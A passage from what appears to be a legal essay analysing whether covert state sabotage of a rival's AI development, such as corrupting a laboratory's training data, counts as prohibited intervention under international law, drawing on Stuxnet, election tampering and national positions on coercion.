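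She finds this distinction in what governments have said after attacks. Britain spoke of a "flagrant violation of international law" when Russian military intelligence disrupted Ukrainian transport and other targets. It also accused Russia of disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty over NotPetya, malware that struck Ukraine's government, financial and energy sectors. When Britain and the United States blamed Iran for stealing access to accounts at private universities, companies and charities, neither mentioned international law. With Australia, they called WannaCry, ransomware that they attributed to North Korea, a criminal use of cyberspace. WannaCry fits the pattern badly, since it also disrupted British public hospitals. In these statements, governments tended to reserve legal accusations for attacks on a country's core systems, but the statements do not establish a settled rule about private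 targets.

Suppose State A corrupts the training data of a private laboratory in State B. If its only aim is to help one of its own companies win customers, this is commercial sabotage. State B's prosecutors would have a case, and State B might complain of a breach of sovereignty, but its freedom to make policy is hardly affected. If State A instead aims to stop State B as a country from obtaining advanced AI, the laboratory is only a means to that end, and the operation begins to look like indirect interference with the state. Sabotage under MAIM is of this second kind, because its sole purpose is to frustrate a rival power.

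State A's aim is not enough by itself. On Moynihan's approach, the operation must also actually or potentially affect what State B does as a state, so the laboratory's links with the government matter. Public money is a fairly weak link, because a government that gives tax relief to thousands of firms does not make each of them an instrument of policy. The link is stronger if the government founded the laboratory and pays for it. Military use is a stronger link than public money, since defence is a central function of any state, and sabotaging a model that the army has commissioned or relies on interferes directly with defence policy. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, treats function as decisive for AI agents, meaning AI systems that act with some independence. On its account, international law protects agents that carry out inherently governmental functions such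 as health care and social services, whether a public or a private body deploys them.

A national AI strategy is good evidence that the government has made a policy choice. In a Lieber Institute analysis, Corn and Jensen note that China has publicly announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, so an operation meant to slow Chinese research is hard to describe as a dispute with a few companies. They also think that whether the corrupted data are public or private may matter for the reserved domain. Yet most governments now have an AI strategy, and these strategies tend to be very broad. If a mention in one were enough, an attack on any start-up would be interference with the state. The better test is whether the target's failure would set the policy back.

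This test also covers a state that has no AI strategy and leaves AI to the market. The International Court of Justice gives the choice of an economic system as an example of a protected matter, and relying on private enterprise is such a choice. Damaging one company does not deprive a state of that choice, but crippling the two or three laboratories on which its whole AI industry depends might. Moynihan sees a similar distinction emerging between attacks on whole sectors and attacks on single firms.

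### Pressing a state to keep its obligations

Even if State B is normally free to decide on its AI development, State A may reply that State B has lost that freedom by breaking the law. Milanovic accepts the principle that coercing a state to meet any existing obligation, whether from a treaty or from custom, is not intervention. He imagines an army that is using social media to incite genocide, and another state that shuts down the accounts by a cyber operation. The operation takes away the first state's control over something it had no right to do. On this view, sanctions that press Russia to end its war against Ukraine are not intervention either, because Russia has no discretion to wage it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 and the Finnish government also exclude measures that compel a state to meet its international obligations.

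The objection is that this invites every state to enforce the law as it sees it. States often disagree in good faith about what an obligation requires, and usually no court can settle the matter. The enforcing state might also inflict harm disproportionate to the breach, or avoid the conditions that the law places on countermeasures.

Milanovic concedes that his argument permits some unilateral action, which he regards as unavoidable in a system without a central authority. He argues that when states disagree about the law, the enforcing state acts at its own risk. If it has misread the law, the matter was within the reserved domain and its coercion was prohibited intervention. The International Law Commission takes the same position on countermeasures. He answers the concern about excessive harm by noting that other rules still apply. An operation that does not breach the non-intervention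 rule may still violate sovereignty, human rights or trade law, and the state responsible must then satisfy the usual conditions for countermeasures.

This reply works better for open measures than for secret ones. A government that imposes sanctions publicly can expect its target to dispute the legal basis, and perhaps to sue. A government that secretly corrupts training data runs little risk of having to defend its reading of the law. The motive is also suspect when states are racing to develop AI. Wu, in a note for the *Harvard International Law Journal*, argues that states often use lofty pretexts to cover self-interest when they interfere for another country's supposed good, and that the law should scrutinise such interference more strictly. State A may honestly believe that State B's project threatens humanity, but it also gains a lead if the project fails. On Milanovic's test, State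 A's motive does not matter, only whether the obligation exists, so State A must name the obligation.

### The duty to prevent harm to other states

The most promising candidate for a legal limit on a state's freedom to decide about its AI programme is the long-standing duty not to let its territory be used to harm other states. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration (1941), which concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter, the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), which concerned mines laid in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice stated the principle more broadly, holding that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

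The International Court of Justice gave a much fuller account of the duty in July 2025, in its advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion is not binding, but it carries great authority. The duty arises where there is a risk of significant harm to the environment, and the Court measures that risk by probability and severity together. A state must then act with due diligence, a standard of care that grows stricter as the risk grows. It must regulate and monitor both private and public operators, assess risks and, in some cases, notify and consult other states. It may not delay action merely because the science is uncertain, and it fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of a risk.

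Under these requirements, State B would have to supervise its AI laboratories, find out what their models could do to people abroad, and perhaps warn other governments before a dangerous training run. These duties would apply even if the laboratories were private.

Whether the duty applies to AI is uncertain. Extending it to AI would be reasonable, but no court has done so. The Court spoke throughout of harm to the environment, and an AI system that disabled another country's banks or slipped out of its developers' control would not harm the environment in any ordinary sense. The environmental duty arguably grew out of a wider principle against harming other states, as most participants in the climate proceedings argued when they relied on the mines case. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities also cover harm to persons and property, but only where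 it results from the activity's physical consequences. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" obliges states to take care over the AI agents developed on their territory. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that lawyers have barely worked out who is responsible, and who pays, when AI causes harm across borders.

The evidence of danger is also weaker for AI than for climate change. The International Court of Justice demanded a high standard of care on climate because the risk was "indisputably established", and it relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Researchers have reached no comparable agreement about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. The precautionary approach partly compensates for this, since it obliges a state to take a plausible danger seriously before anyone has proved it. But it supports a duty to investigate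 and adopt safeguards more readily than a duty to stop the programme.

State A would face a third difficulty even if the first two disappeared, and I think it is the decisive one. The duty is one of conduct, so a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent harm, but the law does not usually prescribe the means. The Court regarded the danger of climate change as beyond dispute, yet it left states some discretion over how to regulate their emissions, while warning them not to treat that discretion as an excuse for inaction. Under Milanovic's test, a matter stays within the reserved domain as long as the state has some discretion over how to comply. If climate change has not removed energy policy from that domain, the less certain danger from AI can hardly have removed AI policy.

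Other law on dangerous activities follows the same approach. According to a United Nations history of the subject, the International Law Commission worked from 1978 on liability for harm arising from lawful activities. The topic's title implies that an activity may be both hazardous and lawful. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states kept their reactors but concluded conventions on early notification of nuclear accidents and mutual assistance.

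In theory, if no safeguard could make a project tolerably safe, due diligence might leave State B with no lawful choice but to halt it. To rely on this, State A would need very strong evidence about a system that nobody has yet built. Without such evidence, State A may not press State B to abandon AI. Assuming that the duty of due diligence extends to AI, it may still press State B to assess the risk or regulate its laboratories, and this would not be intervention.

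The disabling operation fails this test because State A demands the end of the programme. The corruption operation also fails because State A does not ask State B to comply with anything. The reasoning about incitement to genocide does not apply to the corruption operation, because that reasoning depends on a flat prohibition. Corrupting the data makes State B's model worse without improving State B's regulation.

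### AI treaties and the nuclear contrast

A treaty could supply the flat prohibition that the general duty lacks, but no treaty in force limits how capable an AI system a state may build. Most international instruments on AI are not binding. The St Andrews Law Review describes two of these: a 2021 UNESCO recommendation and a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments endorsed in 2023. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, will bind the states that join once it takes effect, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence.

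The voluntary instruments still have some relevance, because the International Court of Justice said that non-binding standards can help to determine how much care a state must take. A government that ignored every accepted safety practice would therefore find it harder to show diligence. Older treaties also forbid particular uses of AI. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention has no right to develop biological weapons, with or without AI. A project with that purpose is outside the reserved domain, but a general-purpose model does not fall outside it merely because somebody might misuse the model for biology.

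Nuclear programmes are different because states have made specific promises about them. By 1970 both Iraq and Iran had ratified the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as states without nuclear weapons. They promised not to make or acquire any, and to accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of declarations and inspections. Neither was therefore free to build a bomb, but the treaty expressly preserves the right to peaceful nuclear energy, so each could still in principle decide for itself whether to build a civilian reactor.

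Iran's obligations became stricter in 2006, when the UN Security Council required it to suspend enrichment. Iran rejected the demand, but if the Council had the authority to make it, Iran was already under a duty to stop the activity that Stuxnet later disrupted at Natanz. On Milanovic's reasoning, one can therefore argue that Stuxnet did not interfere with Iran's reserved domain. This argument does not answer the charge that Stuxnet was a use of force, and the Council had not authorised anyone to enforce its demand by sabotage. State A cannot make the same argument, because State B has made no promise about AI that resembles Iran's promises about nuclear weapons. The parallel that Hendrycks and Khoja draw between MAIM and American action against Iran therefore fails on this point.

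A future treaty could close the gap. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) argues that AI needs some collective action by states because dangerous systems will not stay within one jurisdiction, and he looks for lessons in earlier efforts to outlaw certain weapons and drugs. The effect of such a treaty would depend on its terms. If the parties agreed never to train a model above a stated size, State B would not be free to do so, and pressure to make it comply would not be intervention. If they agreed only to license their laboratories and assess risks, each would keep its choice of means, and a demand to shut a programme down would still intrude on the reserved domain. An inspectorate would also help, because State A could cite an independent finding of breach instead of its own intelligence reports.

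A treaty binds only the states that join it. If State B stayed out, it would remain as free as before to decide about its AI programme. A treaty that authorised its members to act against rogue data centres everywhere therefore could not by itself make data centres in a non-member's territory lawful targets. State B might also join and later withdraw. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Once a valid withdrawal took effect, AI development would return to State B's reserved domain, unless the treaty's limit had by then become customary law.

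## The restrictive account of coercion

International law leaves State B free to decide about its AI programme, so State A breaks the non-intervention rule if it coerces State B over that decision. On the restrictive account, coercing a state means putting pressure on its will. A saboteur who conceals both the damage and its cause applies no such pressure, so most covert sabotage would fall outside the rule. This account has two forms. One is a closed list of coercive acts, and the other is a test that requires a demand backed by a threat. They give the same answer for most covert operations but different answers for Stuxnet.

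### The closed list

On the narrowest view, a state coerces another only by using force, threatening force or supporting armed groups on the other's territory. The argument for this view is based on UN General Assembly negotiations about intervention between the 1960s and the 1980s, in which governments could agree to condemn force and support for violent overthrow but little else. Developing countries also wanted to outlaw economic pressure, but Western governments generally opposed a ban.

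The *Nicaragua* judgment fits the list reasonably well, because the International Court of Justice found intervention in American support for the contras. Nicaragua had also complained that the United States suspended aid, cut its sugar import quota and imposed a trade embargo. The Court held, without giving reasons, that these measures did not breach the rule. It may have thought that economic pressure of this kind is never coercive, or it may have declined to settle a question on which governments disagreed.

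The list can grow if governments agree on new items. A customary rule against stopping another state's election or falsifying its vote count may be close to forming. A rule against sabotaging a research programme has far less support, so a lawyer who accepts the list must either find that the operation involved force or conclude that there was no intervention.

Few governments now describe the rule so narrowly. Denmark's position, published on the Cyber Policy Portal, is that measures involving neither direct nor indirect force can still be coercive. The CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, an online collection of national positions, includes a 2024 African Union statement that applies the rule to intervention by armed, political, economic "or any other means". Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, pointed out in 2023 that a ban on intervention that covered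 only force would add nothing to the existing ban on force. The list also cannot cover a new method until governments agree on it, and most have published no view on cyber operations.

### A demand backed by a threat

The broader form of the account describes coercion as a kind of extortion. One state demands that another do something, or stop doing something, within the target's reserved domain. It threatens harm if the target refuses, and may carry out the threat. The harm need not concern the matter in dispute. Canada's example, in the CCDCOE collection, is a cyber operation that disrupts a major gas pipeline and so compels a government to change its position in energy negotiations.

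The demand does not have to succeed to be coercive. Helal (2019), in *On Coercion in International Law*, points to Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in 1914 and the Soviet ultimatum over Berlin in 1958. Both failed, but it would be absurd to say that this made them non-coercive. Krass added the practical point that requiring success would penalise states with good cyber defences. A bluff also counts as coercion. If State A threatens an attack it does not intend to carry out, and State B reasonably believes the threat and gives way, State A has still changed State B's conduct by pressure.

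The coercing state also does not have to put its threat into words. Russian officials denied threatening Ukraine until February 2022, while their army gathered on its border, but the Ukrainians easily understood the threat. The target does, however, need some idea of what the other side wants and what will happen if it refuses.

This way of thinking is much older than cyber operations, although it was not there from the start. When the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel set out a principle of non-intervention in 1758, he denied that any state had "the smallest right to interfere in the government of another", which makes no mention of coercion. Later writers narrowed the principle. Oppenheim's *International Law*, long a standard treatise, describes the forbidden kind of interference as "forcible or dictatorial, or otherwise coercive". To dictate is to give an order, and an order needs somebody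 to receive it. (The same passage goes on to speak of depriving a state of control, and supporters of the control account start from those words.)

Twentieth-century treaties and resolutions continued to treat coercion as pressure that a government feels and gives in to. The Friendly Relations Declaration refers to subordinating a state's sovereign rights. The Charter of the Organization of American States more explicitly forbids economic or political measures used "to force the sovereign will of another State" and obtain advantages from it. Other branches of international law use the word in a similar way. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using unlawful force against another. The International Law Commission holds a state responsible for coercing another into breaking the law only if the victim had "no effective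 choice but to comply".

A demand is coercive only if it is backed by a threat of sufficiently serious harm, and lawyers disagree about how serious the harm must be. They agree that a threat of force is enough. A broader view includes threats to violate any of the target's legal rights, such as those under a trade agreement, and a still broader one includes severe harm that is lawful in itself. English blackmail law is similar. Asking for money is legal, and revealing a true secret usually is too, but threatening to reveal the secret unless the victim pays is a crime. The European Commission's proposal for an instrument against economic coercion, which became EU law in 2023, required harm above a "certain qualitative or quantitative threshold" that depended on the ends pursued and the means used. The impact had to be sufficiently serious or, where there was only a threat, the threat had to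 be credible. Such criteria still leave hard cases. For example, Greece kept its northern neighbour out of NATO for years until the country agreed to call itself North Macedonia, and it is unclear whether that was coercion or hard bargaining.

The choice of threshold often makes no difference for a threat of cyber sabotage, because damaging another state's computers would usually be unlawful anyway. The choice matters if there is no rule of sovereignty. Switching off a computing cluster without breaking anything might then be lawful, so a lawyer challenging a threat to do so would have to show that the harm was severe.

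### The governments closest to this view

No government has explicitly adopted the demand test. The Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany come closest among the states that have defined coercion, but their definitions differ in ways that affect how they apply to sabotage.

In 2019 the Dutch government conceded that the meaning of coercion had "not yet fully crystallised", but said that in essence it meant compelling a state to act, or refrain from acting, in a way it would not choose voluntarily. It added that the aim must be to change the target state's behaviour. Switzerland said in 2021 that coercion occurs when one state seeks to cause another to act, or not to act, in a way it otherwise would not. The Swiss wording does not require a threat, so it could also cover tricking a state into acting differently.

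Germany's definition, also published in 2021, is the most demanding of the three. The foreign state must significantly influence or thwart the target's internal processes on a matter in its reserved domain, and the target's will must be "manifestly bent". Sabotaging a research programme can fairly be described as thwarting it, but both conditions must be met, and a failed training run that engineers attribute to bad luck does not bend a government's will. Germany also requires an intention to intervene and warns against assuming coercion too early.

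The CCDCOE collection, which runs to 2024, lists no later statement by any of the three. Austria joined them that year with a position that defines coercion as seeking to compel a state to change its behaviour. It goes further than they do by applying this definition even to elections, so that tampering with the results could be intervention "if undertaken to compel a state to involuntarily change a government policy". The African Union's statement is similar in defining coercion as a policy designed "to impose restraints on the will" of another state, but it adds that the restraint need not be total.

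The Dutch, Swiss and German positions support the restrictive account but do not quite commit those states to it. None of the three has said that the target must be aware of the pressure, though it is natural to infer this from their references to will, compulsion and behaviour.

### Why secret sabotage falls outside the demand test

In the corruption operation, State B's government may respond to the poor results by spending more, dismissing the head of the programme or postponing the release. It makes these decisions for its own reasons, on the facts as it understands them, and it has received no instruction to stop. Most importantly, it cannot end the harm by giving in, as a victim of extortion in theory always can, because it does not know that giving in is possible.

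Philosophers make the same distinction. Wheatley (2019), in *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare*, a paper on cyber operations against elections, borrows an example from the legal scholar Peter Westen. If someone pushes you into a swimming pool, they have forced you into the water, but we would not normally say that they coerced you, because coercion requires an act of will by the person coerced. Wheatley concludes that, on the standard understanding, a clandestine cyber operation is not coercive because it does not try to change anyone's conscious behaviour. He then argues that this understanding is too narrow, at least for elections.

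Helal accepts the restrictive account's premise that coercion is a bargaining strategy for making an adversary change its conduct, but he does not accept its result. He holds that a cyberattack on matters in the reserved domain breaches the non-intervention rule even if it destroys nothing, and he does not limit this to attacks that come with a demand. It is hard to see how State A can be bargaining with State B if State B does not know that State A is involved. Either the attack is coercive for some other reason, or Helal has in mind attacks that the victim can connect with a dispute.

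If State B finds the corrupted data a year later and traces it to State A, it still has no demand to accept or refuse, so discovery alone does not make the operation coercive. The operation could take on a coercive meaning if State B concludes that the sabotage will continue for as long as the programme does. Even then, the Dutch and German positions require that State A intended to send that message. State A had no such intention if it counted on permanent secrecy, but it might have if it deliberately left clues, in which case the sabotage is hard to distinguish from a veiled threat.

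### Stuxnet under the closed list and the demand test

The UN Security Council had required Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006, and the United States and Israel openly wanted the same thing. But the malware hid the sabotage, so Iran did not know that the failing centrifuges had anything to do with its refusal. No one offered to leave the machines alone if enrichment stopped. The operation therefore fails the demand test, because nothing that Iran could see connected the harm to the demand.

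Scholars of strategy, who study whether cyber operations can make an adversary give way, reached the same result. Under one demanding standard, an operation counts as coercion only if the target knows who is coercing it and what they want. Stuxnet does not meet this standard, and most of these scholars class it as sabotage. The 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia do not meet it either, because the attacker's identity was unclear.

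The Sony Pictures hack of 2014 is a better example of coercion. The hackers wanted the studio to drop a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, and it cancelled the Christmas release after the large cinema chains pulled out, though it later showed the film in fewer cinemas and online. The strategists' finding suggests that the demand test matches what they mean by coercion, but it has no legal authority, because they are not interpreting the non-intervention rule and Sony is a company.

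Under the closed list, by contrast, Stuxnet was coercive even though Iran was unaware of it, if it was a use of force, as most lawyers think. Use of force is the first item on the list, and the Dutch government likewise says that it always meets the definition of coercion. Wheatley disagrees. He considers force coercive only when a state uses it to make another state do something, and he thinks wrecking a machine does something to its owner without making the owner do anything.

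The closed list therefore covers Stuxnet and the demand test does not, although the closed list is supposedly the narrower form of the account. The difference rarely matters in practice, because a state that has used force has already broken a more serious rule. It makes no difference to the corruption operation, which escapes both tests because spoiling data is very probably not force and no demand comes with it.

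### Making a programme look hopeless

A lawyer for the victim state might reply that secret sabotage does influence the victim's will, only more slowly. If a programme keeps failing for no visible reason, its leaders may decide that it will never succeed and close it down, which is the policy change the saboteur intended. One participant in the Stuxnet operation described a wish to make the Iranians feel stupid, which suggests that the operation targeted morale as well as machinery.

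Some of the national positions leave room for this argument. The Swiss definition would cover such sabotage if read literally, because the saboteur seeks to cause a decision that the government would not otherwise have made. Costa Rica's 2023 statement describes coercion as depriving a state of the capacity to make "free and informed choices", and a government that closes a healthy programme because of faked failures has not made an informed choice. Austria gives as an example of intervention a state that spreads false stories of corruption about another government until that government resigns, although this involves neither a demand nor a threat.

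On the restrictive account, deceiving people and coercing them are different wrongs. Domestic law generally treats a contract obtained by fraud separately from one obtained by threats, even though the victim can escape either contract. Wheatley also distinguishes manipulation by false information from coercion, with one exception. He accepts that a person can coerce another's mind by a sustained pattern of behaviour that destroys the capacity to decide, such as brainwashing or gaslighting (manipulating people into doubting their own sanity).

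Wheatley's test for coercion is whether a state acted with the objective of leaving its target no choice but to do a particular thing. A saboteur who wants to delay a programme, and would be pleased if the target abandoned it, is aiming at much less than that. Stuxnet resembled gaslighting in that Iran's officials lost confidence in engineers who had done nothing wrong, but Iran's leaders could still use their own judgment and chose to continue enriching uranium.

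The argument from hopelessness therefore works against the looser definitions but is weak against the demand test itself. It also depends on the saboteur's aim, which is difficult to prove. A state that only wants to stay six months ahead, for example, does not need its rival to abandon anything.

### The case for keeping coercion narrow

The best reason to define coercion narrowly is that the non-intervention rule has no exceptions. A court therefore cannot ask whether a coercive measure served a good purpose or was proportionate to it. Criminal codes are often more flexible. In German law, for example, a non-violent threat is criminal coercion only if a court considers it reprehensible given its aim. Since the international rule has no such test, a broad definition would outlaw useful pressure along with harmful pressure, and governments would soon ignore the rule.

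This reasoning tempts lawyers to deny that a measure is coercive when they really believe it is justified. A trade embargo kept up for decades to change a country's government is coercive in any ordinary sense. The argument is also weak when applied to secret sabotage, because governments publicly defend sanctions as a normal part of foreign policy, but none has defended corrupting a rival's data in those terms.

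States need room to put pressure on one another, and the closed list provides it by leaving out economic measures. The demand test provides less. When Turkey held up Sweden's entry to NATO and asked for extraditions in return, it made a demand and attached a consequence to refusal, so under this test only a high threshold of harm would keep its conduct lawful. The demand test does protect rivalry in which no state makes a demand. A state may hire away another country's best scientists, subsidise a competitor or refuse to sell that country a component. All of these can set back a foreign programme, and they would be hard to exclude under a definition based only on damage.

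A narrow definition of coercion also keeps intervention distinct from less serious violations. In a 2024 statement reproduced by the CCDCOE, the Czech Republic says that intervention differs from a breach of sovereignty because intervention intentionally aims to influence a state's "free will and choice". If every harmful intrusion were coercive, the two rules would largely merge, and intervention would no longer be the more serious charge.

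The remaining argument for the restrictive account is certainty, which its two forms provide to different degrees. The closed list is fairly certain, apart from the familiar disputes about what counts as force. The demand test leaves unsettled how much harm a threat must carry, but one can usually prove that a state made a threat and what it wanted, because a threat has to reach its target to work. It is generally easier to establish that State A sent a message than to work out what its agents hoped to achieve by corrupting a few files.

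### Secrecy as a defence

Under the demand test, a state coerces its rival if it issues a warning and gives the rival a chance to comply, but not if it strikes without warning and hides the evidence. Better concealment therefore strengthens a state's legal position. Applied to MAIM, the test would oddly make a public threat to sabotage any bid for AI dominance easier to condemn as intervention than the secret sabotage itself. Lawyers who work on disinformation have a similar complaint. A paper from R Street, a Washington think tank, argues for an interpretation of the non-intervention rule better suited to an age in which states use covert deception strategically.

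Defenders of the account can answer that an act outside one rule may still be unlawful under another. Burglary is not blackmail, because the burglar makes no demands, but it is still a crime, and the law of blackmail is not defective for leaving it out. The comparison holds as long as international law has another rule that prohibits secret, non-destructive operations. If such an operation breaches the sovereignty rule, State B has a remedy and the restrictive account leaves no great gap. But the British government maintains that there is no sovereignty rule, and if it is right, secrecy may be a complete defence after all.

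Secret vote tampering is harder to reconcile with the restrictive account. Suppose State A alters the count in State B's election so that State A's preferred candidate appears to have won. State A makes no demand, and the plan works only if State B does not notice, because a government that knew would annul the result. Yet governments mention this example of cyber intervention more often than any other. Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the US State Department, said in 2016 that manipulating another country's election results would be "a clear violation of the rule of non-intervention", and the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said much the same in 2018. Even Germany, which describes coercion as bending a state's will, accepts that disabling election technology may be intervention if it substantially changes the results.

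Supporters of the restrictive account have tried to avoid this problem in several ways. Those who defend the closed list can say that vote tampering falls under a separate prohibition that governments are still creating. That explains the governments' statements, but it means that tampering was not intervention when they made them. Austria's approach covers tampering meant to force a change of policy. It would not cover tampering by a state that simply preferred the other candidate, and few governments would accept that.

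Wheatley proposes a more ambitious solution, in which an actor can coerce someone by using them as an instrument to get what it wants. A gunman can threaten you until you hand over your money, or he can march you to a cash machine and press your finger to the screen. He has coerced you in the second case too, even though you made no decision. Similarly, a state that hacks an election count makes the election commission declare a false winner. It acts through an organ of the target state, which cannot resist because it does not know about the hack. On this view, the scale of the hack is irrelevant, and a failed attempt also counts as coercion.

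If Wheatley is right, vote tampering can be coercive without a demand and without the victim's knowledge, but the rule does not cover most sabotage. Stuxnet broke Iran's centrifuges, but it did not make any Iranian authority perform an official act. Corrupting training data comes closer to coercion, because Wheatley speaks at one point of getting the target's computer to do something, and State A does get State B's computers to produce a poor model. But a training run is not a public decision like the declaration of an election result, and treating it as one would stretch his argument well beyond the case he made it for.

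### Whether the target must know

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 records a split among its experts over whether a state can be coerced without knowing it. The majority thought that it can. Both sides accepted the definition of a coercive act as one "designed to deprive another State of its freedom of choice", so that it acts or refrains from acting involuntarily. The first half of that definition supports the majority, because a state can lose a choice without noticing. The reference to acting involuntarily fits the minority view better, because it suggests a state that gives in reluctantly.

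The majority has the stronger argument on fairness. The law seldom makes a wrong depend on what the victim knew, least of all when the wrongdoer acted deliberately and hid the act from the victim. A knowledge requirement would also produce odd results. An operation against an election would not be an intervention on polling day but would become one months later, when investigators found the altered files, even though the attacker had done nothing more.

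These points do not defeat the demand test, however, because it does not treat knowledge as an extra condition. The demand requirement already implies knowledge, since a threat cannot put pressure on a target it never reaches. If coercion does not require a demand, there is little reason to require knowledge either. The experts' underlying disagreement is about what coercion is, and the majority's answer is difficult to reconcile with the restrictive account, even though their definition uses the same terms.

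Governments have not yet taken a position on whether a state must know of an operation to be coerced by it. An assessor who takes the minority view can rule out coercion if State B never knew of the sabotage, unless the operation amounted to a use of force. Under the majority view, the assessor must still determine whether State A deprived State B of a choice without its knowledge.

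## The wider account: taking away a state's control

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that one state can coerce another without the victim's knowledge, which makes sense only if coercion does not require a demand. Milanovic explains in full how this is possible with his version of the control account, under which State A coerces State B if it materially removes State B's ability to control a matter in its reserved domain. He also keeps the demand test.

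A threat leaves the target state able to choose but attaches harm to one option, whereas taking away control prevents the target from carrying out its choice. This difference affects where the harm must fall. If State A makes a demand, the harm can fall on anything State B values, because the demand links the harm to the protected matter. The American embargo, for example, damages Cuba's trade in order to change its system of government. Without a demand there is no such link, so the operation itself must interfere with the protected matter.

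Milanovic points out that people already use "coercion" in this way. A police officer who handcuffs a suspect, searches a house or freezes a bank account coerces the person concerned, whether or not the officer first gives an order. The account also has a basis in Oppenheim's treatise, whose passage on dictatorial interference continues "in effect depriving the state intervened against of control over the matter in question". Supporters take these words to mean that loss of control is what makes interference coercive. But on the passage alone, they could equally state an additional condition, so that interference must be dictatorial and must also deprive the target of control.

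Moynihan's definition of coercion starts with pressure, but in practice it covers much the same operations as Milanovic's. In the Chatham House study, she finds nothing in the legal sources that requires the coercing state to seek a change of policy. She argues that when a state covertly disrupts another's sovereign functions, the disruption is itself the outcome it wants to compel. This makes the requirement of pressure very easy to meet, since a state that commits sabotage always wants the damage it causes.

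### Four cases without a demand

Milanovic's main argument is that lawyers already accept several kinds of intervention in which nobody demands anything, such as altering the vote count in another state's election. He thinks that anyone who calls this intervention must logically accept the control account. That is slightly too strong, because Wheatley instead explains the result by treating the election commission as the hacker's instrument. But Wheatley's explanation does not need a demand either, so the example still shows that the demand test is incomplete.

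Funding rebels is the case with the best legal authority. The Friendly Relations Declaration forbids states to organise, finance or incite armed activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another government, and the International Court of Justice held that American support for the contras was intervention. Neither the General Assembly nor the Court made a demand part of the rule. A defender of the restrictive account could reply that the contras case did involve pressure, because Nicaragua accused the United States of trying either to overthrow its government or to make it accept American demands. Milanovic argues that funding rebels is intervention because a government fighting a foreign-funded army cannot fully govern its own territory.

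Premature recognition is a weaker example. If State A recognises a breakaway region of State B as independent before it meets the legal criteria for statehood, lawyers have traditionally treated the recognition itself as intervention. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the twentieth century, wrote that this was generally agreed. Milanovic says that State A reduces State B's control by denying its authority over part of its territory. But recognition is only a declaration. State A rejects State B's legal claim without materially removing anything, and the separatists may already hold the region by then.

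Policing on foreign soil raises a different difficulty. If State A's officers arrest a fugitive in State B without permission, lawyers generally consider this a breach of sovereignty and, in at least some cases, an intervention as well. State A has done something material and used a power that belongs to State B, but it has not deprived State B of that power, because State B's own police can still make arrests.

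A sceptic could conclude that these are four separate prohibitions. The ban on supporting rebels has its own sentence in the 1970 Declaration, the rule on recognition comes from the law on how states are formed, and the rule on foreign arrests comes from the law of jurisdiction. Milanovic answers that legal concepts seldom work as closed lists. For example, governments never agreed on a complete list of acts that count as force, yet lawyers apply the prohibition of force to new weapons.

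The four cases share a feature that is narrower than loss of control. In each, State A makes a decision that belongs to State B, or helps its chosen side to make it, such as who wins an election, who rules the country, whether a region is independent or whom to arrest. Moynihan similarly connects coercion with an unauthorised exercise of authority. A principle based on this feature explains all four cases, including the two that fit Milanovic's wording badly, but it would not cover an outsider who merely makes a government project fail. It would also do little to distinguish intervention from the lesser wrong of breaching sovereignty, because lawyers already treat the usurpation of governmental functions as such a breach.

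The traditional cases therefore show that coercion does not always require a demand, but they are weaker evidence that every material loss of control is coercive. Governments' recent statements about cyber operations are better evidence for that broader claim.

### Governments that refer to control

Australia said in 2020 that means are coercive if they effectively leave a state unable to control or govern inherently sovereign matters. It gave three examples, none of which involves a demand: manipulating the electoral system to change an election result, and intervening in the fundamental operation of parliament or in the stability of a financial system. The British attorney general had given the same examples in 2018.

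New Zealand's statement of the same year, reproduced by the CCDCOE, goes further. It defines coercion as an intention to deprive the target state of control over its inherently sovereign functions, by anything from "dictatorial threats to more subtle means of control". Those functions include national security and border control. Its examples include vote tampering, a long and coordinated disinformation campaign that significantly undermines a state's public health efforts in a pandemic, and cyber activity that deliberately causes significant damage to critical infrastructure or stops it from working. Under the last example, an attacker who switches off a power grid may have intervened even if he wants nothing from the target government.

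Norway's 2021 statement treats deliberately shutting down another state's power supply or telecommunications as intervention if the attacker does it to compel that state to take a course of action. For elections, Norway requires only that the attacker intends to alter the result. Norway and New Zealand therefore agree about tampering with votes but may disagree about sabotaging infrastructure.

The United Kingdom gave the most detailed statement in 2022. Its attorney general, Suella Braverman, accepted that forcing a state into a specific act or omission is coercive, but said that coercion "can be broader than this". She adopted Oppenheim's language about depriving a state of control. Governments, she added, should be ready to consider whether disruptive behaviour is coercive even if nobody can identify a particular course of conduct that the victim was forced into or prevented from taking.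 (Britain has an added reason to define coercion broadly, because it does not accept a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations.)

Braverman then gave examples from four sectors:

- In medicine, an operation might stop hospital computers, disrupt the dispatch of ambulances or interrupt the supply of essential medicines and vaccines.
- In energy, it might prevent power stations from operating, or block access to pipelines and depots so that the national supply chain stops.
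- In the economy, it might disrupt the systems a state needs to conduct monetary policy or collect taxes, or those that support lending, saving and insurance.
- In elections, it might change the count or prevent voters from registering.

She referred to "covert" operations in each sector, which suggests she was not thinking of open blackmail. However, she also said the operations must restrict or interfere "coercively", and that every case depends on its facts. Her list shows which activities the British government wants to protect, but leaves some doubt about what an attacker must do to them for the operation to count as intervention.

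Canada's 2022 statement combines the two accounts. It covers activities whose coercive effects would "deprive, compel, or impose an outcome on" the affected state. Its gas-pipeline example fits the demand test. In its other example, the attacker makes no demand but disables an election commission days before the vote, which keeps many citizens from voting and so influences the result.

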